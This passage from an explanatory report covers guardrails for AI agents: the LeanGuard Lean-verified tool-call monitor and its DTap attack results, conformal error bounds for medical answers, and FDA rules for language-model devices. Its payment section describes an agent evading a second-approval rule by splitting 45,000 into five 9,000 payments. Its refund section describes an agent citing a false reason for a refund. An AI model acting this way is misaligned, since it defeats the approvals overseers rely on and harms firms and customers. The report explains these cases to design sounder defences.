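Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, built a monitor in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. LeanGuard allows a call only if

- at least one permit applies,
- every applicable requirement holds,
- no forbid applies, and
- no check fails because data are missing or malformed.

Rules can refer to earlier events. For example, they can require an agent to look up an order before changing it and let the agent exchange it only once. The researchers proved that, for every policy and every history, LeanGuard allows a call only if the policy's formal meaning allows it. The proof covers the decision program but not the choice of rules. A language model drafted the rules, and people corrected them.

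They first tested it on τ²-Bench, the simulated customer service benchmark, with five open Qwen models and 278 tasks per model. Without the monitor, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that broke the formal policy, compared with none when it was on, as the design ensures. Task completion was 72.7% without the monitor, 68.9% when the monitor only refused calls, and 70.9% when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint. The difference between 72.7% and 70.9% could be due to chance.

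The drawback was much greater on DTap, a benchmark that combines ordinary tasks with attempts to make agents do harm. The agents had permission to read the customer's own records and public data but not to change anything. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed and the share of direct attacks that succeeded. Direct attacks put harmful instructions in the user's request.

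| Field | Tasks completed, no monitor | Tasks completed, LeanGuard | Attacks successful, no monitor | Attacks successful, LeanGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Finance | 86.7% | 0% | 35.6% | 0% |
| Law | 9.2% | 0% | 55.0% | 0% |
| Medicine | 45.9% | 0.3% | 53.8% | 14.2% |
| Telecoms | 75.1% | 75.3% | 55.1% | 2.4% |

The telecoms tasks rarely required changing a record, so the monitor stopped attacks there without reducing ordinary work. In finance, the agents completed 150 of 173 ordinary runs without the monitor and none with it, so the lack of successful attacks there is weak evidence about a monitor that permits trading. Across all fields, ordinary task completion fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

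LeanGuard stopped 835 share orders because they named no price, a problem that permission to trade would not have solved. Such market orders execute at whatever price is available, so the monitor could not determine their cost in advance and blocked them by default. A bank could require a maximum price with every purchase, but some orders would then go unfilled.

None of the attacks that still succeeded involved a permitted change to a record. The harm was in the agent's reply, such as a manipulated diagnosis, and a monitor of tool calls does not check replies.

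Large US banks have taken a similar read-only approach to customers' own agents. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), these agents can view accounts but cannot move money on their own.

### Five payments of 9,000

Suppose a firm requires a second person to approve any payment over 10,000, and the monitor enforces this with the Cedar rule above. An agent tries to pay an invoice for 45,000. The monitor blocks the payment, so the agent makes five payments of 9,000 instead. Each one complies with the rule, but nobody has approved the 45,000. An agent can end up doing this just by retrying with smaller amounts until a call succeeds.

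The firm can apply the limit to the day's total instead. If *a* is the proposed payment and *S* is the sum already sent that day from the same account to the same payee, the monitor allows the payment without a second approval only if

*a* + *S* ≤ 10,000

The first payment passes because it brings the total to 9,000, which is below the limit. The second would bring the total to 18,000, so the monitor stops it and refers the invoice to a second person.

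The new rule needs a record of earlier calls, because standard Cedar evaluates each call separately. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes Dogwood, an extension whose rules can use earlier events in a session. If the five payments were made in five sessions, a rule limited to each session's history would treat every payment as the first. The firm therefore needs a record for the whole account, including payments that staff or other programs made that day.

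Agents often send several calls at once, so the monitor must also handle payments that arrive together. InfoQ (2026) warns that a policy can work when calls arrive one at a time but fail when they overlap. If the monitor checks all five payments before recording any of them, *S* is zero each time and all five pass. It has to process them one at a time and add each amount to *S* before sending the money. LeanGuard and the monitor from Shivakumar and colleagues both record a call before the tool runs.

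Recording the amount first creates a problem when a payment fails. Suppose the connection drops during the first payment and the bank does not know whether the money left. If the monitor keeps the 9,000 in *S*, it prevents a double payment but also refuses a legitimate retry. Shivakumar and colleagues' monitor does not restore the allowance even after a known failure. A firm that wants to retry needs a trusted way to confirm that no money moved and then subtract the amount from *S*.

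The day's total only approximates what the firm wants to control. Two unrelated invoices for 6,000 each from the same supplier now need approval, while one invoice paid in daily instalments of 9,000 does not. Adding up payments by invoice number would handle both cases if the invoice numbers are correct and the record goes back far enough.

A longer history can also take more time to check. InfoQ adds that Dogwood's history rules do not support the formal analysis available for Cedar, so engineers cannot use it to compare what two policies permit. This limit comes from Dogwood's current tools, since LeanGuard and *Agenra* both have proofs about rules that use history, though *Agenra*'s proofs assume one call at a time.

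Even widening an agent's permissions can disrupt legitimate work. Shivakumar and colleagues give an example about deleting files that also applies to payments. Suppose an agent may pay supplier B once under one permission and supplier A once under the next, and the monitor uses the first permission that fits. A manager then widens the first permission to cover either supplier. If the agent pays A first, it uses up the wider permission and can no longer pay B, although it could pay A a second time. In a test of 51 revisions, the researchers' checks approved all 21 that preserved the existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one.

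### A refund for something that never happened

A monitor can also allow an action requested for a false reason. Suppose a shop lets its agent refund up to 300 for a lost parcel. The agent requests 150 and enters "lost parcel" as the reason, but the parcel arrived yesterday. The monitor allows the refund because the amount is below the limit and the reason is on the approved list.

Purchases raise the same problem. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can make an unauthorised purchase while staying within a card's limit. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that the bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised. The bank may therefore be unable to tell that the purchase was unauthorised.

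Some of Mondl and colleagues' hospital rules have this weakness. One allows a search of patient data only if the stated purpose is "patient care", but the agent states the purpose itself. Another blocks a prescription until the user confirms that allergies have been reviewed. The software looks for words such as "allergy", "checked" or "none" in the user's earlier messages, so "I have not checked her allergies" could count as confirmation.

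The shop can check the delivery company's records instead of relying on the agent's stated reason. LeanGuard does this with facts such as an order's status, reading them from the database and ignoring the agent's claims.

LeanGuard ties each customer approval to one exact action and lets the agent use it only once. In the tests, a language model simulated the customer's confirmation screen and sometimes produced wrong approvals, including one that left out the customer's payment limit. A bank can avoid this by showing the exact payment in its own app and having the customer press a button to approve it.

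Other reasons for a refund, such as a hotel guest's complaint that the room was dirty, can't be checked against a record. The hotel can have a person decide those refunds, or let the agent pay small amounts on the guest's word, up to a yearly limit for each guest.

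## Putting a number on the errors that remain

The hospital in the examplin case can prove that no record above the patient's limit reaches the pharmacy, provided her kidney result is right. It has no proof that the result is current or that the message to her is correct, so it needs to know how often results are out of date and messages are wrong. People have to check a sample of cases to estimate this, and the size of the sample limits how low an error rate the hospital can claim.

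### Counting clean cases

Suppose a pharmacist checks *n* randomly chosen messages and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a pharmacist reads 3,000 messages and finds no errors, that supports a claim that the error rate is at most 0.1%, because at any higher rate the pharmacist would have found at least one error more than 95% of the time. Supporting a claim of at most 1 error in 100,000 messages would take about 300,000 messages without an error. At five minutes each, one pharmacist would need about 14 years of full-time work to read them.

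The bound rises quickly if the pharmacist does find errors:

| Errors found in 3,000 messages | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% |
| 4 | 0.13% | 0.31% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.57% |

The upper bound on the error rate also rises if the pharmacist overlooks some errors. If the pharmacist notices only 80% of them, the bound is 3/(0.8*n*), or 0.125% after 3,000 messages with no errors found.

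These statistical bounds no longer hold once the hospital changes the model or takes on a new group of patients. The hospital can send the stored requests to a new model, but the pharmacist has to read all the new messages. If the hospital starts serving dialysis patients and the sample contained none, the 3,000 clean messages provide no evidence about the error rate for those patients.

Hand-picked tests have a similar weakness. A developer who writes 3,000 test requests learns how the system handles requests that developers think of, which may not include one from a patient who counts her dose in half tablets.

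Repeated tuning is harder to notice. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a prompt on the same 3,000 cases, and each version has a true error rate just above 0.1%. Each has nearly a 5% chance of making no errors on those cases. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version makes no errors is about 64%, and the developer will probably choose that version and claim an error rate that is too low. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends choosing the settings on one set of cases and then testing the final choice once on another set.

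### Asking the same question again

If a model fails on the same questions every time, asking it 30 questions 100 times each does not produce 3,000 independent cases. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently models answer simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 families of four similar questions, and 18 models answered each question six times.

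The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a family four times. The same five models averaged 86%. Differences between models were much larger on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

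GPT-6.2 Astra had 97.8% accuracy on one try and scored 92.4% on the stricter measure. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have scored about 70% on that measure (0.978<sup>16</sup>). It scored higher because it mostly failed the same questions every time, so repeating those questions would have added almost no evidence. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

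These percentages do not apply to ordinary requests, because the test included only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, which is a greater concern for scanned prescriptions than for typed messages. A hospital that wants a bound on its error rate should therefore count the number of different requests it tests, not the number of answers. Repeating some requests would show whether two patients with the same question would get the same advice.

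### Choosing the error rate first

Ordinary testing measures the error rate of a finished system. With conformal prediction, the developer chooses an error rate first and uses labelled cases to find a threshold that achieves it. For example, the developer of a model that answers multiple-choice medical questions might want it to give a list of options that contains the right one at least 90% of the time.

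1. The developer sets aside 500 questions with known answers that played no part in building the system. These are the calibration cases.
2. Software gives each case a score that is high when the model did badly, for example one minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
3. It sorts the scores. With *n* cases and a permitted error rate *α*, the threshold is the *k*th smallest score, where *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Here that is 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, so the threshold is the 451st smallest score.
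4. For each new question, the software scores every option as if it were the right one and lists those at or below the threshold.

The proof needs only one assumption about the data, exchangeability, which means that the 500 calibration cases and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The score of the new question's right option is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 501. The right option is on the list if its rank is 451 or lower, and the chance of that is 451/501, or just over 90%.

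The proof holds however good or bad the model is, but a poor model produces long lists. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested two models, Qwen and Jais, in 24 settings. In every setting, the share of lists that contained the right answer, called coverage, was within 0.6 percentage points of the target. At a 90% target, Qwen's lists contained on average 63% of the options in English and 78% in Arabic. For a quarter of the English questions and 40% of the Arabic ones, the list contained every option, so it was certain to include the right answer but didn't help a doctor find it.

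### Removing doubtful claims

A free-text answer has no list of options, but software can split it into claims and remove the doubtful ones. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to choose the cut-off:

1. A language model splits each calibration answer into separate claims, and people mark each claim as true or false.
2. Software gives every claim a confidence score. One method asks the model the same question five more times and counts how many of the new answers repeat the claim.
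3. For each answer, the software records the highest score of any false claim. Removing everything up to that score would leave no false claim in the answer.
4. It sorts these recorded scores and takes the 451st smallest of 500 as the threshold, as before.
5. In a new answer, it keeps only the claims that score above the threshold.

On average, at least 90% of filtered answers then contain no false claim. The guarantee covers whole answers, so readers don't have to combine the error rates of, say, 20 separate claims.

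Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three sets. For short biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to about 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points. In one biography, the filter removed a journalist's birth date and award nominations but kept the claims about his career.

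An answer also counts as correct if the filter removes all its claims, because it then contains nothing false. Suppose only 10 answers in 100 have any content left, and 7 of those are fully supported. The system then scores 97% correct (90 + 7) and meets a 95% target, although 3 of the 10 answers with content contain an unsupported claim.

Real systems can come close to this. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) applied the method to systems that search for documents in several rounds. With a 95% target, 95.8% to 97.2% of responses met the standard, compared with 55.6% to 76.0% without the filter. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, they repeated the test with agents that decide when to search again. The table shows the errors that remained in both studies with the 95% target.

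| Model and question set | Answers with any content left | Claims kept | Full support among answers with content |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 11% | 5% | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 10% | 4% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 48% | 31% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna agent, HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna agent, Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna agent, TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% |

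The small calibration sets probably explain part of the loss. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on sets of 30 questions. For a 95% target, 31 × 0.95 rounds up to 30, so the threshold is the highest of the 30 scores, and one confident false claim can raise it enough to remove every claim from most other answers. With 500 questions, the threshold would be the 476th lowest score, so the 24 highest scores would not affect it. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters claims about images, reports that abstention fell substantially when the calibration set grew from 100 to 200 examples and then levelled off.

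A better confidence score also keeps more true claims from being removed. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a small model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim matched or beat much larger language models at scoring claims, with less than a hundredth of the computation. But no scorer kept many true claims at the strictest targets.

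### Flagging sentences for review

Deleting a sentence from a hospital summary can be as dangerous as leaving a false one in. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, therefore flag doubtful sentences for a clinician. They use conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction that can limit other kinds of error. Here the error is a summary that contains at least one unsupported sentence without a flag. If *f* of the *n* calibration summaries have this error at a given threshold, the threshold is acceptable when

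(*f* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

With 350 summaries and a limit of 15%, up to 51 may have the error. The software picks the acceptable threshold that produces the fewest flags.

A second set of flags marks important sentences in the source that the summary left out. This requires two thresholds, one for importance and one for absence from the summary. Bedi and colleagues show that calibrating the first and then adding the second can break the guarantee, because the second removes flags that were counted when the first was calibrated. They instead test pairs of thresholds in an order fixed in advance, starting with the pair that flags the most, and stop at the first pair that fails. The fixed order avoids the problem of the developer with 20 prompts. A 15% limit with 95% confidence requires at least 19 calibration documents, since 0.85<sup>19</sup> is just under 5%.

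In tests on five kinds of medical text, both error rates averaged below 15%. The software flagged 8% to 24% of summary sentences and caught 83% to 95% of the unsupported ones. Finding omissions took far more reading, with the software marking an average of 236 of 358 source sentences for one hospital's discharge summaries. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians themselves found 60.3% of omissions with the flags and 50.4% without them. Clinicians and flags together covered 79.0%, and reviews took no longer with the flags.

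The guarantees apply to errors as GPT-5 labelled them. Clinicians also read 46 of the documents and marked sentences they considered unsupported. The software had flagged 88% of those sentences.

Labels can distort a guarantee much more than this. Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, had a model write ten reports for each of 97 chest X-rays. Radiologists judged 39.4% of the model's reports acceptable and rejected 30 of the 97 original reports written by doctors. Scores from CheXbert, a program researchers often use to compare a generated report with the original, did not correlate positively with the radiologists' verdicts.

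The researchers then used CheXbert to calibrate sets of reports that should contain an acceptable one 70% of the time. By the radiologists' standard, one method's sets contained an acceptable report only 67% to 68% of the time, with about five reports in each set. Another method reached 75% to 76%, but its sets contained nearly all ten reports, so a radiologist would save little time. A hospital that wants a guarantee about clinical quality needs clinicians to label the calibration cases, or at least to check that the automatic labels match their judgment.

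### Deciding when to abstain

A system can also answer only when its confidence is above a threshold and send other requests to a person. If the limit on wrong answers is set as a share of all requests, the system can meet it by abstaining often, which is also the weakness of Amazon's soundness figure. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) instead limits wrong answers as a share of the answers the system gives.

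Abstention cannot make a weak model useful at a strict target. Suppose the model would get a share *μ* of all requests wrong, and at most a share *α* of the answers it gives may be wrong. If it answers a share *p* of requests, the errors lie either among those answers or among the requests it passes on:

*μ* ≤ *αp* + (1 − *p*), so 1 − *p* ≥ (*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*)

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) applies a bound of this kind to finding names in text, with an error limit of 10%. A 72-billion-parameter model with an error rate of 24% must abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs, and a 3-billion-parameter model with an error rate of 42% must abstain on at least 35.6%. A system could reach these minimums only if it could tell exactly which answers are wrong, so real systems have to abstain more often.

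Financial firms can use this approach to decide which fields of a document need a person's approval. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) describes software that estimates the probability that each extracted field is correct, partly by comparing the page with earlier documents of similar layout. It automatically approves fields whose probability is above a threshold, and sets a separate error limit for each type of field. Suppose a bank tests one threshold on account numbers, and 2,000 pass, of which two are wrong. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is then 6.3/2,000, or about 0.3%. The bank also has to report what share of fields passes, since a low error rate saves little work if staff still check nearly everything.

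Comparable published figures for legal work are hard to find. A law firm could calibrate a claim filter the same way, but lawyers would first have to label every claim in several hundred answers.

### A minority behind the average

Conformal guarantees are averages over all cases. Suppose common cases make up 95% of a hospital's requests and the system is right on 92% of them, but it is right on only 52% of the rare ones. The average is

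0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 90%

The system meets its 90% target while failing nearly half of the patients with rare conditions.

*Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* found an imbalance of this kind in intensive care, where a GPT model predicted early death from notes on a patient's first 24 hours. Coverage was above 90% overall but notably lower for patients who survived. On the medical questions in Arabic and English, coverage also varied with the length of the list. Qwen's single-option lists, which a doctor may trust most, were right 86.7% of the time in English and 78.1% in Arabic, below the 90% target for both.

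The hospital can calibrate each group separately, which gives every group its own threshold and 90% guarantee. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) reports that Liu and Wu extended Mohri and Hashimoto's filter to groups in 2024. Each group then needs enough labelled cases of its own, and a random sample of 500 contains only about 25 rare ones. With 500 calibration cases, the true rate for a given threshold is usually within three percentage points of the target, but with 25 it can be more than ten points off.

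The hospital would have to label about 10,000 randomly sampled cases to get 500 rare ones. It can save most of that work by searching its records for rare cases, as long as it samples fairly among them. Combining categories raises the number again. Five age bands, two levels of kidney function and three languages make 30 groups, which require 15,000 labelled cases at 500 each. With enough categories, each patient would be her own group, with no labelled cases.

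**Changes in the mix of patients.** Suppose the hospital opens a specialist clinic and rare cases rise from 5% to 20% of requests. With the old threshold, the average falls to 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 52% = 84%. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal prediction under covariate shift*, showed how to correct this by giving more weight to calibration cases of the type that has become more common. Each rare case now counts 0.20/0.05 = 4 times and each common case 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84 times. The software then sets the threshold to cover 90% of the total weight.

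Reweighting makes the data less informative because a few cases count for more. In this example, the 500 weighted cases give about as much information as 340 unweighted ones. Reweighting also corrects only the average error rate, so the rate may still be higher for rare cases than for common ones. It cannot help with a group that is missing from the calibration set, and it assumes that the system handles each kind of case as it did before.

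A model update breaks that assumption. Chen and colleagues calibrated a claim filter on labelled claims from GPT-4 and then used it on claims from the much smaller Qwen3-4B. The share of answers without a false claim could fall below the target, especially for mathematics problems and strict targets. In another test, they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and the share dropped sharply. Adding such false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target if they were common enough there, but the filter also left many more answers empty. A hospital that changes its model therefore needs labelled answers from the new model.

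### One number for the whole prescription system

Suppose the hospital wants to know how often its assistant leads a patient to take too high a dose of examplin. Two validators check each message against the record. The figures below are invented and cover 100,000 requests.

| How it happens | Calculation | Patients | Assumption |
|---|---|---:|---|
| The stored kidney result looks normal but is out of date | 0.1% of requests | 100 | No later check catches it, because all of them use the same result |
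| The record exceeds the limit although the kidney result is right | The dose check blocks it | 0 | The code is correct and there is no other route to the pharmacy |
| The message gives a higher dose than the record | 2% × 10% × 10% | 20 | The two validators miss errors independently of each other |
| Total | | 120 | |

The estimate is 0.12%. Adding the rows doesn't require the failures to be independent, because if one request fails in two ways, the sum counts it twice and overstates the number of patients affected.

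Multiplying the rates in the last row assumes that the two validators miss wrong messages independently. The model writes a wrong message in 2% of cases, and each validator misses 10% of wrong messages, so 20 patients receive one. With the correlation of 0.5 from the earlier example, that number rises to 110, and if both validators miss the same messages, it rises to 200. The total therefore lies between 120 and 300 patients, unless the validators tend to miss different errors. Even models from competing companies can fail together. On one question in Kelly and colleagues' test, 15 of the 18 models went wrong, although they came from three companies.

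The 10% miss rates must also hold for the errors this model makes. If the hospital measured those rates by planting obvious mistakes in good messages, the real ones are probably higher.

Multiplying the first row by the validators' miss rates as well would be a worse mistake. It would cut the figure from 100 patients to one, even though neither validator can detect that a kidney result is out of date.

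The hospital can avoid the multiplication by following 3,000 randomly chosen requests from start to finish and giving each patient a new blood test. It should find three or four failures if the true rate is 0.12%, and about nine if it is 0.30%. Four failures would still leave an upper bound of 0.31%, so this check could not rule out the worst case in the estimate.

The average also hides a higher risk for a minority of patients. If 5% of requests come from patients with poor kidney function, the 100 patients in the first row are all among those 5,000, so the risk in that group is at least 2%, compared with about 0.02% for everyone else. The hospital cannot identify these 100 patients from its records, because their stored results look normal, but it can refuse to renew examplin without a recent blood test. That would probably prevent more overdoses than a third validator, which could prevent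 at most 20 if the first two are independent.

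## What health regulators accept

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has not set a maximum error rate for systems built on language models, so the hospital can't tell from an error estimate of 0.12% whether it may offer its renewal service. The evidence the FDA requires depends on whether the software is a medical device, which depends on who receives the advice and what they can do with it.

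### When decision support is a medical device

In US law, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory instruments or patterns such as a heart tracing.
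- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely primarily on the software.

Small changes can turn exempt software into a device. The examples below come from Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the version issued on 29 January. The left-hand column includes software the FDA exempts and software for which it does not intend to enforce its device rules.

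| Exempt or not enforced | Device | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours | No time for review |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Also analyses the image | Type of input |
| Suggests next steps from single blood glucose results | Analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor | Type of input |
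| Recommends treatments to a clinician | Recommends treatments to a patient | Who receives the advice |

The 2022 version of the guidance required software to offer more than one recommendation. The FDA now tolerates a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* says it is unclear how a manufacturer would show this. It also points out that the guidance is based on what software is for, not how it works. A product that uses a language model can therefore still be exempt, but adding a guardrail does not make it exempt.

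But guardrails can help software meet the independent-review condition. The FDA recommends that the software identify its inputs, warn of missing or unexpected values and show how its logic applied to the patient. It also recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the software, including the results of any clinical studies. In the examplin case, a rule layer could show a clinician the requested dose, the limit, the date of the kidney result and the version of the dosing sheet. A language model can write a similar explanation, but it may not match how the model reached its answer.

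One exempt example in Innolitics' transcript is software that alerts a clinician to low potassium when someone prescribes the heart drug digoxin. An alert about kidney function and examplin would probably be exempt too. If the same program sends its advice to the patient, it meets the definition of a device, although under separate policies the FDA does not enforce device requirements for some low-risk patient software.

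The FDA does not exempt software for urgent decisions, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the reasons. It is concerned about *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. A clinician may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, objects that the FDA supports this concern with a single 2004 article published by an aerospace institute, and adds that physicians make urgent decisions all the time.

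### Telling a model to stay within the exemption

A chatbot that accepts any question can move from exempt support to device-like advice within one conversation. Hardian Health considers OpenEvidence's status unclear for this reason. A physician can describe one patient to OpenEvidence and receive one specific diagnosis.

A developer might try to prevent this by describing the exemption in the prompt and telling the model to stay within it. *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether two popular models would keep to such limits. Both readily gave device-like advice across a range of scenarios. Newer models may follow the instruction more often, but a prompt cannot guarantee this.

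The developer can narrow the product instead. The FDA's examples of exempt software include programs that give clinicians recommendations on a prescription drug consistent with its current approved label. A program that accepts only a drug name and a diagnosis, and returns only passages from the label, cannot produce a diagnosis of its own. Ordinary code can enforce both restrictions exactly. However, the product answers far fewer questions, which is a loss for a physician with an unusual case.

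### An insulin app with a conversational interface

Sources disagree on whether the FDA has authorised any device built on a language model. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive after August 2026 that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI. Yet in June 2026 the company UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical software with patient-facing language models (McGuireWoods, *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, 2026).

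UpDoc's app helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a "Conversation Service" and a separate "Clinical Service" but never mentions a language model. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, the language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm sets the dose. Both accounts could be true if the FDA regards the product as a dose calculator, the category in which it cleared the app.

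The app works as follows:

1. A clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose.
2. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, doses taken and symptoms by voice, chat or keypad. A connected glucose meter can also send readings directly.
3. Software calculates the next dose from the clinician's plan.
4. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

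The last step fails closed. According to the company's summary, published with the FDA (2025) clearance letter, the app also limits each change to 20% of the dose unless the clinician sets another limit. If the app reduces the dose repeatedly, a clinician must review the case.

The FDA cleared the app because it judged the app substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator. UpDoc submitted tests of its software and cybersecurity, along with studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. It did no clinical testing. The app's guardrail, the separation between conversation and dosing, probably made this route possible, because the FDA could compare the dose calculation with d-Nav's. The FDA's summary does not call this separation a guardrail.

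The separation does not protect against a wrong input. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the software records 150, the calculation will be correct for the wrong reading. Neither public document gives an error rate for turning speech into numbers. The 20% limit contains a single mistake, since a dose of 40 units can rise only to 48. Repeated mistakes could do more harm. If the plan allows an increase every three days and every reading is too high, four increases within nine days bring the dose to

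40 × 1.2<sup>4</sup> ≈ 83 units

unless the clinician's maximum stops it earlier. A hospital that uses such an app should therefore check that every plan has a sensible maximum, and connect a meter where it can.

### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the FDA approve certain changes together with the device. In its guidance on such plans for AI devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe each change, the tests it must pass and its risks. A manufacturer that keeps to the approved plan can then make the change without another submission.

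UpDoc's plan covers changes such as a new default glucose range, a newly approved insulin and instructions in Spanish or Mandarin. Every software test must pass, and glucose values from a new source must match manually entered ones exactly. The FDA summary also requires every change to "maintain deterministic insulin dosing logic", so UpDoc cannot use the plan to let a language model choose doses.

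The categories do not include replacing the language model. UpDoc would have to assess whether a new model could significantly affect safety, for example by misunderstanding more readings. An exact match is a reasonable requirement for data from a meter, but no developer can prove an exact match for speech. A more realistic test would be a statistical bound on the share of misheard readings, measured again for each model and language.

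### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (FDA, 2026). According to the agency's web page for the paper, it does not set out what evidence the FDA will expect in future submissions, so a vendor cannot claim to comply with it.

The paper would judge a product's risk by what the software does and by how much harm a wrong output could cause. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels of activity. The examplin assistant could perform any of them:

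| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Non-directive | Explains what examplin does |
| Directs an action | Tells the patient to halve her dose |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Prepares a renewal for a physician to approve |
| Acts autonomously | Sends the renewal to the pharmacy |

Physician approval moves the assistant down from the highest level, but a dose check doesn't, however well it works, because the assistant still acts on its own. The check could still count in the tests the FDA envisions, since the agency wants manufacturers to evaluate the finished device. A language model's score on a medical exam would not be enough, but a hospital could test the model and its guardrails together.

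The FDA proposes evaluating generative AI devices in two steps, which it compares to physicians' exams and supervised practice. Generative AI has too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all, so the first step, *benchmarking*, runs the device on fixed sets of test cases. The second step, *clinical confirmation*, would examine how the device performs with real patients' data or in real workflows. One option is shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside normal care without affecting it. Clinicians could also judge the device's answers, or actors could play patients.

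Lenz sees these as new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do. She criticises the paper for not explaining how developers should write the requirements that determine the pass marks. The number of test cases is also undecided. The 3,000 clean messages in the earlier example would support a limit of 0.1% on wrong messages, but nobody knows yet whether the FDA would accept that limit or a sample of that size.

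Many device manufacturers build on another company's model, and that company may change it at any time. The FDA is asking how manufacturers can detect and respond to such updates, such as through contracts or technical controls, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Model developers could also file confidential information with the FDA for device manufacturers to refer to. Filing would be voluntary, so a hospital still needs to run its own tests after each update.

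The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz doubts it will, because the agency has offered this trade before and been reluctant to make it. Monitoring would also have to find rare errors in ordinary use, which takes as much expert reading as finding them in a test.

The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Formal guidance may be years away. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but issued its main guidance on them only years later.

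Some generative products can reach patients sooner. A pilot called TEMPO exempts companies from the authorisation requirement while they collect data from real use. MedTech Dive mentions Limbic, whose voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. The FDA has also given "breakthrough" status to several generative tools, including two that draft chest X-ray reports. Neither taking part in the pilot nor having breakthrough status means that the FDA has found a product safe and effective.

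### Europe and the United Kingdom

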